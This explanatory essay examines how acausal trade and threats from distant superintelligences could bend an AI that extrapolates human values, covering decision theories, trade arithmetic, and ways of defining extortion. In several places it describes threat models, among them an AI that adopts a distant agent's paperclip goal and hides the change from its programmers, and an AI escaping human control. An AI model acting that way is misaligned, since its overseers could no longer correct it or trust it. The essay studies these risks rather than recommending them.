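# Acausal trade and threats as risks to an AI that extrapolates human values

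## Value extrapolation and decision theories that respond to distant agents

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a goal that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and would then act on the wishes they turned out to share. Some writers on AI safety worry that superintelligent agents in remote parts of the universe, or in other universes, might influence such an AI even though it can never meet them, because it models them and they model it. The influence might come through a threat or through acausal trade, in which each agent serves the other's values because it expects the other to do the same. "Acausal" means that no signal passes between them. The distant agents need not exist, since the AI acts on its beliefs about them.

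How serious the worry is depends on how the AI works out people's wishes and on the rule by which it makes decisions.

### What CEV asks of an AI

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would have chosen had he known where the diamond was, and "extrapolating" for working that out. Extrapolating is easy when the choice is between two boxes, but to choose a goal for a superintelligence, Fred would need years of learning and reflection, and different possible versions of him might reach different answers.

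The proposal improves people in several ways before consulting them. They know more, so their wishes no longer rest on factual mistakes. They think faster, which Yudkowsky extends to thinking better. They are also closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but gives a high-minded reason. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at the plan once his hatred faded, then the killing is not part of his volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on an AI alignment reference site that states the idea in its later form, describes this last improvement as better self-knowledge and self-control.

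Yudkowsky also wants the process to include people's effects on one another, because a version of someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would not be a fair guide to what that person would become. The extrapolated people, the idealized humans whose conclusions the process computes, therefore form something like a society, in which they can argue and presumably also bargain.

The "coherent" part concerns what happens when people's extrapolated wishes conflict. Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world toward a particular future. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but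 people might never agree about pizza toppings, so it should stay out of that question. Where the extrapolation is too unpredictable or self-contradictory, Yudkowsky would have a young AI stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

CEV is meant to keep one generation's moral errors from becoming permanent. Ancient Greeks who programmed their own values into a superintelligence might have asked for glorious deaths in battle. CEV would let them specify a method for correcting those values instead. It could also help rivals agree in advance, much as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it.

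Yudkowsky nevertheless advises against CEV as a first project. On Arbital, he reserves it for an autonomous superintelligence whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it on a complicated target. An open-ended mission is harder to make safe than a limited one, CEV's goal refers back to itself, and even "know more" involves value judgements that the AI would have to learn. He recommends first building a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited jobs; CEV is his proposal for what to do afterwards. This order postpones the problem of distant agents but doesn't remove it, and an autonomous AI's mistakes would be the hardest for its makers to reverse.

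### Newcomb's problem

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions given what an agent believes and wants. The main theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes as follows. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B.

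An agent that follows causal decision theory compares the effects of its possible acts. Its choice cannot change what is in box B. If the probability that the box is full is *p*, then taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more for any *p*. The agent therefore takes both, but the predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

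An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the world and chooses the act with the highest expected value given that evidence. Taking only box B is strong evidence that box B is full, so it has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $11,000, so the agent takes only box B.

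Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. The agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure and chooses the output that would lead to the best result. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure, so a different output would have meant a different prediction.

Functional and evidential reasoning differ when a correlation involves no prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The standard evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The functional agent smokes because the lesion involves no model of anyone's decisions. A functional agent therefore has reason to respond to distant agents that predict it or reason as it does, but not to those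 that merely resemble it in some other way.

Many philosophers think that taking both boxes is the rational choice and that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of the functional theory, calls it standard lore in his field that irrationality is sometimes rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a choice regardless of how the agent reaches it, and that any agent is free to make that choice. For safety, how an AI built on each theory would behave matters far more than whether its behavior is called rational.

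### Choosing a policy

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see inside both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing that both boxes are full. An agent who sees two full boxes knows what they contain, so under both causal and evidential decision theory it should take everything. But agents disposed to do so nearly always find box B empty.

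The remedy is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it observes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred version of functional decision theory does this too, so the two theories overlap. Both are logical decision theories, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

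| Theory | What the agent compares | Box B opaque | Both boxes visibly full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The effects of each act | Takes both | Takes both |
| Evidential | How good the news of each act would be | Takes B only | Takes both |
| Functional | The results of each output of its decision procedure | Takes B only | Takes B only |
| Updateless | Whole policies, judged before observing | Takes B only | Takes B only |

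Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) introduced the updateless theory with a case in which the cost is plainer. An AI has $100. A predictor tosses a coin and, on heads, asks for the $100. On tails, she pays the AI $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. If her predictions are reliable, an AI with a policy of paying ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an AI with a policy of refusing always has $100. The updateless AI therefore pays on heads, even though it knows how the coin landed and that it will get nothing back.

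Dai asks the reader to imagine being the AI's program. Any computation that calls this program with a given input will receive the same output, so the AI should pick the output with the best results across all the computations it cares about. He suggests that by default these should include every mathematical structure, because all of them might physically exist. An AI that followed this suggestion would treat its choices as affecting other universes as well as this one, and it might give up something here for a gain it would never observe.

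### Dependence without contact

Two agents can be linked in this way without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The causal agent holds her twin's choice fixed, finds that defecting always earns $1,000 more, and defects, as does her twin. The functional agent expects the same reasoning to determine both choices, so she cooperates.

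Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one of them show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 knows what the other will show for the same sum, even though nothing travels between them. They don't need a shared history either, since humans and aliens could independently discover arithmetic and perhaps the same decision theory.

When two agents model each other, each one's choice depends on what its model of the other does, and that modelled agent is responding to a model of the first. If one agent would cooperate only with an agent it predicts will cooperate, the other has a reason to be an agent that cooperates, even if the two never communicate.

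Cooperating can be the better choice even if the two agents don't always choose alike. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version of the dilemma with smaller payoffs: 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. Against an opponent who makes the same choice 90% of the time, cooperating earns 1.8 points on average and defecting earns 1.2. Cooperating is better as long as the choices match more than 75% of the time. With the million-dollar payoffs, that threshold drops to just over 50%. So a faint resemblance to a distant agent could be enough to favor cooperating, if the gains from cooperation were very large compared with the temptation to defect.

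No one has a finished account of when such a resemblance exists. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can recognize its own algorithm when someone else has written it in another programming language or disguised it. In one precise version of the updateless theory, the agent searches for mathematical proofs about what would follow from each policy, but no computer could complete the search, and this version fails in some simple cases. Any claim that distant agents *would* sway an AI therefore relies on a theory that its developers regard as incomplete.

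### Why build an AI that reasons this way

One motive for rejecting causal decision theory is to avoid exploitation. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She never predicts that the buyer will take both boxes, so at least one always contains $3. A causal reasoner must therefore think that at least one of the boxes has a 50% or higher chance of being full. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so the causal reasoner buys it. But the box the buyer picks is full only 25% of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average.

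Causal agents have an incentive to modify themselves to repair such a flaw, but Soares and Fallenstein show that the repair is only partial. A causal agent that expects to be copied and then to face its copy in the prisoner's dilemma will modify itself beforehand to cooperate. After the copying, it sees no reason to make this change, because it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. The modified agent therefore takes account of predictions made after its change but ignores links that already existed. Participants in the forum discussion *Can you control the past* call its theory "Son-of-CDT". The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that self-modification is itself risky, which is a reason to want a theory that an AI would keep. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several updateless theories to find conditions under which agents maintain their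 properties over time.

A commenter on the forum post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* says functional decision theory is intended for the AI that implements CEV or some similarly ambitious goal. In the commenter's view, such an AI would permanently escape human control and forever ignore anything its makers told it to ignore, so they would want it to take even strange possibilities seriously, including simulations and aliens. The post's author replies that a superintelligence will probably reason informally, as people do, and doubts that anyone will program it with a decision theory. This doubt is reasonable, but it concerns how an AI would acquire a decision theory more than whether it would end up with one, since an informal reasoner can also find the case for taking one box persuasive.

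Extrapolating human values might also determine which decision theory the AI uses. Soares and Fallenstein consider having an AI work out which decision theory humans would have wanted given more time, and point out that its makers would first have to trust it to make that decision well. Wei Dai, in *On the purposes of decision theory research*, doubts that humans can settle decision theory before they build superintelligence, and concludes that the AI must be able to find and fix flaws in its own decision theory. Under either approach, an AI that was deliberately built to use causal decision theory could come to use an updateless one.

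These theories are attractive because they consider non-causal links between an agent's choices and what others do, but the same feature exposes an AI to distant agents. A causal reasoner treats whatever it cannot affect as fixed, including a civilization beyond the reach of any signal. A functional or updateless reasoner asks how that civilization's conduct depends on the reasoner's own policy. An evidential reasoner may also respond, since its choice can be evidence about the civilization's choice. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* treats the danger as absent to the extent that an AI cannot model dangerous minds or cannot consider logical decision theories.

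### Where an outside agent could enter

That condition is slightly too reassuring, because the AI's own decision theory matters directly at only one of the three points where influence could enter.

A distant agent could manipulate the evidence an AI uses to determine whose values to extrapolate. An AI might identify the people it serves as the causes of its sensory inputs, for example by inferring that a programmer is typing the text it receives. According to Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a distant superintelligence could run many copies of such an AI, so that the original could not tell whether it was one of them. The AI might conclude that a simulator is the most likely cause of its inputs and serve whatever "people" the simulator had supplied. The attack requires the AI to believe that the distant agent uses a logical decision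 theory, but even an AI that uses causal decision theory is vulnerable, because a simulator would be in causal contact with it.

Distant agents could also influence the simulated deliberation, which is the thinking that the extrapolated people do before they reach a conclusion. Paul Christiano has proposed a formal definition of such a process. The risk here depends on how those people reason. Arbital's entry on CEV suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors approve or veto the result for all humanity, and removing any worry about this check from the extrapolated people's minds. Otherwise, according to the entry, the check could have a "UDT influence" (after updateless decision theory) on the extrapolation, because people who foresaw the veto might shape their conclusions to get past it. If so, a distant superintelligence that the extrapolated people thought about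 might also influence their conclusions.

Finally, even if the process correctly computes the right people's values, the finished AI could still take distant agents into account when choosing its actions. It might devote resources to a distant agent's goals in the hope that its own goals will be advanced elsewhere in return, or it might give in to a threat. In an example from Arbital, the AI models a superintelligence that wants only paperclips and concludes that this agent will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. The choice between a causal and a logical decision theory makes the most difference at this stage.

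Here, an outcome is *bent* if it differs from what the extrapolation process, and the AI acting on its answer, would have produced if no one had tried to influence the outcome. A successful threat bends the outcome, and so does a failed threat that leads the AI to spend some of its resources on defence. An ordinary programming error does not, however bad the result.

An outcome influenced by a distant agent can still be welcome. If the agent would promote human values in its own region in return for a small favour here, the extrapolated people might gladly agree, even though they would have used those resources differently without the offer. But their approval is meaningful only if the agent has not already shaped their deliberation, because an agent that could change their conclusions could also change what they endorse.

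## How a deal with a distant agent could redirect the AI's resources

A distant agent can influence the AI by having something to offer. If the AI expects an acausal trade to serve its goal, it will spend part of its resources on things nobody in its region wants.

### The steps of a trade

The forum post *Acausal trade* describes agents in separate rooms. Each exists only with some probability, acts only in its own room and tries to get as much as it can of whatever it values. It may accept less of that to give another agent more. Since the agents never interact, each has to work out the whole deal alone.

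The AI cannot observe possible partners, so it first uses physics and general ideas about how life and technology develop to infer what kinds of superintelligence the universe probably contains. Then it estimates what they value. A partner that cares only about the paperclips in its own region would gain nothing from what the AI does here, so the AI needs partners that care about what happens elsewhere.

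Next, the AI estimates how closely a partner's choice correlates with its own. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that cooperating with a causal decision theorist would be foolish, because that agent would not cooperate in return.

Agents can cooperate by proving things about each other instead of simulating each other. This avoids an endless regress in which the AI simulates a partner that is simulating the AI. Suppose every agent in a group will cooperate if it can prove that "if there is a proof that we all cooperate, then we all cooperate." Payor's lemma, a short result in logic, shows that they will all cooperate. But the proof requires an exact description of each agent's rule, and the AI can only guess at the rules of agents it has never observed.

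The agents must also settle on terms. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem, but the agents never negotiate, so each has to arrive at the same deal independently. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, the outcome they expect if they reach no agreement. Another is to put everyone's values on a common scale and maximize the total, but Treutlein warns that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never taken part.

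Finally the AI pays, by devoting resources to the partner's goal. It never learns whether the partner did the same.

### A worked example

Suppose our AI and a distant AI each control 100 units of resources. Our AI values flourishing in each region as the square root of the units devoted to it there, so the first few units do much more good than the last few. The distant AI values its own goal in the same way.

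If our AI keeps all 100 units, it gets a value of √100, or 10. If each AI gives 20 units to the other's goal, ours gets √80 + √20, or about 13.4. The best equal swap is 50 units each, which gives about 14.1 and is also the Nash bargaining solution.

If the partner reciprocates only with probability *q*, the 20-unit deal is worth √80 + *q*√20, or about 8.94 + 4.47*q*, which is more than 10 when *q* is above about 0.24. A 50-unit deal needs a *q* above 0.41, while a 1-unit deal needs only 0.05. An AI with these values will therefore find some deal attractive even if it thinks its partner is unlikely to reciprocate, though the deal may be tiny.

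A mistake about *q* can easily turn a gain into a loss. An AI that puts *q* at 0.4 expects the 20-unit deal to be worth 10.7. If the true figure is 0.1, the deal is worth 9.4, and the AI would have done better to refuse. The AI also gets *q* by multiplying several guesses. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the partner exists, an 80% chance that the partner would understand what the AI wants and a 50% chance that the partner would then do its part, *q* is 0.24 and the deal barely breaks even. Someone who trades with a cheat on Earth soon notices and stops, but the AI gets no feedback on whether its partner did its part.

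Strictly, *q* should measure how much more likely the partner is to give its 20 units if our AI gives its share than if our AI refuses. Our AI has no reason to give anything to a partner that would give the 20 units anyway. The example also assumes that the distant region would otherwise contain no flourishing. If 20 units already went to flourishing there, another 20 would add only 1.85 in value, and the deal would be worthwhile only if *q* were above 0.57.

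### Cooperation in a large universe

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Treutlein models, extends this reasoning to a vast number of agents. If the universe is large or infinite, it probably contains many civilizations whose members reason much as we do but want different things. Deciding to take other civilizations' values into account is then evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same. All of them might do better by pursuing a mixture of everyone's goals than if each pursued only its own.

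With so many agents, what happens in the AI's own region hardly affects the total. The other agents' actions matter far more, and some of those agents share the AI's values. If our AI compromises, they presumably do too, and their shared values lose a little in every region they control. The AI comes out ahead only if the gains it expects from agents with other values outweigh this loss, with each group weighted by how common the AI believes it is.

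Treutlein considers a case with two kinds of values, in which agents of each kind may think their own kind is more common. The table applies his formulas to three levels of this belief. The last column assumes that each agent has a billion units of resources and that value grows with the logarithm of resources, which flattens out even faster than the square root.

| Chance that another agent has the other values | Share of resources given away (square root) | Gain over acting alone (square root) | Gain over acting alone (logarithm) |
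|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, the gain shrinks much faster than the belief. Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease" because the agents are less likely to find a partner, and each partner gives less because it expects less in return. If human values roughly follow this pattern, an AI that doubts its partners will redirect only a small part of its resources. With logarithmic values, the gain shrinks much less, so doubt offers less protection against a large diversion.

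Such cooperation is arguably benign because nobody has to threaten anyone, and each party expects to do better by its own standards. Human values, for instance, would get some weight in places no human could reach. Treutlein thinks coercion should play no part in evidential cooperation for this reason, although he allows that threats might matter if agents settle the terms by imagining how a negotiation would go.

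Another reassuring view, acausal normalcy, gives one-to-one deals a much smaller role. It holds that a civilization does better to work out what most others would agree to and act on that, because many partners will then reward the same conduct. Moral philosophers have arguably done something similar for a long time. The norms most likely to win wide support concern boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home. A cosmic version would require a civilization to get consent before filling another's region with copies of itself or its ideas. Most species want to keep existing, so they are unlikely to agree on a rule that others should not exist.

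If this is right, a distant agent that tampered with the extrapolation would break a norm that most of its peers support. But the argument makes such norms plausible without deriving them, and its proponents do not expect AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. Norms that rest on mutual benefit also do the least to constrain agents so powerful that they need little from others.

### How strong the link is

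These hopes depend on a link between the agents' choices. Treutlein considers a universe in which some agents reason cooperatively and the rest do not. The number of uncooperative agents matters little, since a large universe would still contain plenty of cooperative ones. But if the AI thinks that agents with its own values are likely to reason as it does, and is less sure about other agents, then it has the least to gain from the agents it can rely on. An AI that extrapolates human values may well be in this position, because the AIs most similar to it in design would probably be ones that other humanlike civilizations built for similar purposes.

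The mathematics also leaves the terms of a deal open. Treutlein uses "dependency equilibria", in which each agent does what looks best given its beliefs about how others' choices correlate with its own. He proves that any arrangement can be such an equilibrium if it leaves every kind of agent at least as well off as when each pursues its own values. This shows that cooperation is coherent, but a great many arrangements meet the condition, so an AI that offers an even split may get nothing from a partner that was looking for a different one.

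Some agents might also do better by leaving the general compromise and forming a smaller group, and the AI would then have to guess which group to join. Treutlein's analysis assumes that all the agents start from the same prior probabilities, and he says the analysis might fail completely without this assumption. Even if an AI reasons flawlessly from its estimate of *q*, it could have very little basis for that estimate.

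### Deals that people would and would not endorse

Suppose the extrapolation is complete, and the extrapolated people care about flourishing in distant regions. They understand the odds and approve the 20-unit deal, accepting that they will lose out if the partner never does its part.

The deal is riskier if the AI makes it before it knows the extrapolated people's values. The AI might assume square-root values and later discover that these people count every unit equally, as some utilitarians do. They would have had 100 without the deal and have 80 + 20*q* with it, so they lose unless the partner is certain to do its part.

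A proposal for trading with hostile AIs shows how tempting it can be to decide early. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) imagines that humans build an AI that shares their values and run many simulations of civilizations on the verge of building AI. Whenever an AI takes over a simulated world but leaves its humans alive and free, the humans running the simulation give it ten real planets. An AI that takes over a real world cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, so it should be willing to give up one planet, Earth, for a good chance of getting ten. Matolcsi regards this as equivalent to acausal trade between worlds where humans keep control of AI and worlds where they lose it. The humans who keep control give up planets, which the AIs may use for things humans don't value, such as making paperclips.

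Matolcsi wants to promise now that he will take part. He worries that after a million safe years he would become a total utilitarian and no longer think that saving one planet was worth giving up ten. CEV gives authority to what people would want after more thought, whereas this promise is meant to stop him from changing his mind after more thought. In the comments, Wei Dai compares it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replies that a rich adult might well keep the vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money. Another commenter recommends promising only to think the matter through later, which would leave the decision to the people whose values are at stake. The opposing pressure to commit before others do is a separate problem.

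### Partners that do not exist

An updateless AI may even devote resources to the goal of an agent that it knows does not exist. Suppose that a coin toss long ago decided which of two AIs would be built, ours or one with different values, and that the winner would control 100 units of resources. Suppose also that the value achieved for a goal is the square root of the units spent on it. If each AI would keep everything for its own goal, the average value for our AI's goal, calculated before the toss, is 5, because it is 10 if our AI exists and 0 if the other one does. If each would give 20 units to the other's goal, the average rises to 6.7, because the value is 8.9 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. So our AI spends 20 units on the other AI's goal even after learning that it won the toss.

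An AI willing to trade in this way has more partners to choose from, and some of them may offer terms that look very good in advance. But it may give up real resources and get nothing in the real world in return. The AI also needs to decide which merely possible agents to include in the bargain and how much weight to give each, and no observation can correct a bad choice. Agents that start from different prior probabilities might not even agree on who the parties are.

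Whether the extrapolated people would approve depends on whether they care how human values would have fared if the toss had gone the other way. One participant in the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal cares only about the real world and sees no reason to act otherwise. Wei Dai, another participant, no longer fully endorses the updateless theory, although he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows. He objects even more strongly to building it into AIs, because an AI that found the theory consistent on reflection might never abandon it. Such an AI could decide whether to trade with nonexistent partners before the people it serves had considered the question.

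### Paying a partner that no one can identify

A real partner may still want something other than what the AI thinks it wants. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to offering resources to hostile AIs in other worlds. Survivors in one world would not know whether their counterparts in another had lost to an AI that wanted paperclips or one that wanted giant gold obelisks, so they would have to divide those resources among a huge number of possible goals.

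He also doubted that there would be enough survivors to supply the resources for a deal. Matolcsi quotes his estimate for worlds that branch off from ours through quantum events. If success required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, its chance would be about 1 in 4 × 10²², and the survivors could hardly buy one star for the losers with all their matter. Matolcsi replies that the civilizations supplying the resources need only be broadly like ours. The relevant figure might then be humanity's chance of success as it stood 200 years ago, which could be far higher than its chance once the outcome is nearly fixed.

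To handle the variety of goals, Matolcsi suggests that the survivors could choose at random whom to compensate, in proportion to how often each kind of AI arises. A goal held by one AI in a million would then get a millionth of the compensation. Suppose that humans succeed in half of all worlds and offer ten planets for every one they ask for. If a share *f* of the AIs that really take over have a certain goal, and the survivors devote a share *h* of their compensation to it, each of those AIs can expect 10 × *h*/*f* planets in return for the one it gives up. When *h* equals *f*, it can expect ten, however many other goals there are.

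Soares thinks that the payers could not get *h* close enough to *f*. He compares the task to describing a gas that has spread through a box from one corner. Anyone can easily invent an arrangement of particles that looks right, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if run backward in time. Similarly, the payers could easily imagine plausible AIs and spend nearly everything on ones that hardly ever occur. If they underestimate a goal's share by a factor of 16, an AI with that goal gets only about 0.6 of a planet for the planet it gives up, and the deal fails. Each further halving of *h* halves that amount.

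Matolcsi objects that a newly built AI would know no better than the agents offering the deal which AIs really exist, so it could not tell whether it was real or one of their inventions. Soares answers that the AI should favor the simpler explanation of what it sees, which is that it lives in an ordinary physical world. Locating a particular simulation inside such a world takes extra information, and each extra bit halves the hypothesis's probability. Neither persuaded the other, and they discussed letting judges settle the matter for $100.

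Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different AIs. Payers who guessed an AI's goal badly could still influence it if it acts on its chance of being in a simulation. An AI that counts only what its goal receives across all worlds would care about *h*/*f*. For that AI, Soares is right that payment falls exponentially, but it falls with the size of the payers' error rather than with the number of possible goals. A distant agent that wants to buy something from an AI that extrapolates human values faces the same obstacle. It would struggle to tailor a deal to that AI, but would need much less information to make an offer that appeals to a broad class of agents.

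### Inviting outside influence on purpose

Although outside influence can threaten the AI's goal, philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) suggests using it as a fallback, since builders may find an ideal goal such as CEV too difficult to implement. They would give the AI an additional goal that gives other superintelligences a reason to trade with it. If the attempt at CEV instead produced an AI that pursued only paperclips, some of those trading partners might still care about humans and use their influence to help them.

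The additional goal is a "porous" value, meaning it concerns a vast region but takes up almost no room in it. In Bostrom's example, the AI wants every part of the universe that a single observer could see to contain a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. The AI can make a cookie in its own region but not in regions beyond its reach. A superintelligence in one of those regions could make one using almost none of its resources, in exchange for some influence over what our AI does.

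Bostrom combines the two goals in a formula. When the main goal's score *U₁* is not negative, the AI maximizes

*U* = *U₁*(1 + γ*U₂*) + ε*U₂*

Here *U₂* is a number from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of alien superintelligences that make a cookie, and γ sets how much the AI cares about it. The tiny ε term makes the AI value cookies even if *U₁* is zero.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies, all equally valuable to its main goal. Bostrom says it would give up as many as 10⁹ galaxies to persuade another 1% of alien superintelligences to make a cookie. That figure seems to be a slip, because a rise of 0.01 in *U₂* increases *U* by only 0.1%, which is worth about 10⁸ galaxies. He then supposes that the aliens capture 1% of the value of the trade, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. He concludes that humans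 would still get a thousand galaxies. With the corrected figure they would get about a hundred, still a large gain over none.

If the main goal turns out to be right, this insurance diverts resources from it. With γ at 0.1, an AI that had correctly extrapolated human values would give up as much as an eleventh of its galaxies to get every alien superintelligence to make a cookie, even though the extrapolated people might not care about cookies at all. Bostrom therefore presents the idea as second best, and he notes that an AI that implements CEV might already trade with other superintelligences to whatever extent humans would want.

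The design could also encourage waste. If the AI counts the fraction of superintelligences that make cookies, a distant one can gain influence by making copies of itself, and rivals might put as many resources into copying as the influence is worth. Bostrom would count only superintelligences that arose independently, but then each would have a reason to prevent others from arising. He would also exclude any that our AI could have affected, and perhaps count only a fixed number of the nearest ones so that the influence is not divided among too many.

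Choosing partners that resemble humans is even harder. Bostrom considers making the cookie a copy of the human genome, which a civilization with the same DNA could find by examining its own. In a small universe, probably no one else would have that DNA, but a universe large enough to contain such a civilization would also contain, for almost any other genome, an AI that wanted it. A superintelligence with no resemblance to humans could then make a random genome and expect some AI to reward it for doing so.

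## What counts as a threat, and when making one pays

A distant agent with nothing to offer the AI could instead plan to harm something the AI cares about unless the AI complies. The plan is a threat if its purpose is to change the AI's behavior. Many writers call this extortion or blackmail. An AI that accepts acausal trades but refuses to give in to threats would have to tell the two apart, which is difficult.

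### Telling a threat from an offer

Most definitions of a threat rely on a default, which is what would happen if the agent making the demand left the target alone. An offer leaves the target better off than the default if the target accepts, while a threat leaves it worse off whether it gives in or suffers the penalty.

Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion as a series of moves. The extorter can let the default happen or make a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter decides whether to carry out the threat. Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter, but the victim would have preferred the default. Carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default. In ordinary bargaining, each side threatens only to walk away, which leaves the other where it started.

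The default is hard to choose. Armstrong points out that during the Cuban missile crisis, Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union took it to be that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. In a dispute over a pay cut, a union may start from the company's usual pay and the managers from the need to make a profit. Negotiators also try to shift the default. A negotiator who warns that his army may get out of control presents the harm as something that will happen by itself. If two people must trade food for water or die, it is unclear whether their deaths can be the default, since neither would let that happen.

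Another test is based on the target's reputation. A demand is a threat if the target does better when others expect it to refuse, and an offer if the target does better when others expect it to accept. Kidnappers have little reason to seize the children of someone who never pays ransoms, whereas a person who never buys anything misses good bargains. Under this test, the default is what the other agent would do if it thought making demands of this target was useless.

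A case from the discussion of Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* is difficult for both tests. A child is drowning in a pond, and a passer-by tells the child's father, who cannot swim, that he will rescue the child only for $1,000. If the default is that the passer-by does nothing, the child drowns, so the demand is an offer and the father should be glad of it. If the default is what any decent person would do, the passer-by rescues the child for free, so the demand is a threat. The definition does not determine which default to use.

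Under the reputation test, the passer-by's demand is a threat if he would jump in even knowing that the father would never pay, because the father then gains from a reputation for refusing. If he would walk on instead, that reputation would lead to the child's death, and the demand is an offer. The same words can therefore be a threat from a kind man and an offer from a callous one. One commenter points out that this rewards people for making themselves callous, because their threats then look like offers. The commenter answers that nobody would do so without expecting victims to respond, so the father should want a reputation for refusing such people too. But the father risks his son's life if he relies on this, because he cannot tell a man who became callous for profit from one who was always callous.

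Nesov doubts that "blackmail" is a basic concept in decision theory. By the time the target has to choose, the default is no longer possible. The target faces two options, one of which the other party prefers, and the payoffs alone are not enough to tell whether the situation is a threat or a trade. Without a default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, so an enemy might claim credit for the "charitable gift of not blowing up your car". Nesov suggests that a situation feels like blackmail when the mind has already concluded, by a process it cannot observe, that it should not cooperate. For example, a father who feels blackmailed at the pond may have judged that the passer-by would save the child anyway. If so, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" relies mostly on intuition.

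This objection weakens the default test more than it weakens the reputation test. How an agent's behavior depends on what it expects from its target is a fact about that agent, whatever the target feels. But a target that knows this fact already knows which policy is best, so it gains nothing by calling the demand a threat. An updateless AI might therefore not need the concept of a threat. Its designers would need the concept if they wanted to give the AI a rule against yielding to threats. To follow that rule, the AI would have to work out what others would have done if it had been a different kind of agent, and decision theorists have no agreed method for doing this.

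The reputation test helps classify deals with hostile AIs. An AI that would take Earth apart for raw materials whether or not anyone could offer it something to stop is not making a threat, so a deal to spare Earth is a trade. If it endangered Earth only because it expected such an offer, it would be committing extortion.

### When a threat pays

Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of vast future suffering, gives an example of a threat in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and Bob has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

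Suppose Alice always presses the button when Bob refuses, and Bob pays with probability *p*. On average she gains

1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*)

dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. Now suppose Bob considers only this one case and thinks that Alice would press the button with probability *e*. Refusing costs him 10,000*e* dollars on average and paying costs $1,000, so he pays when *e* is above 10%.

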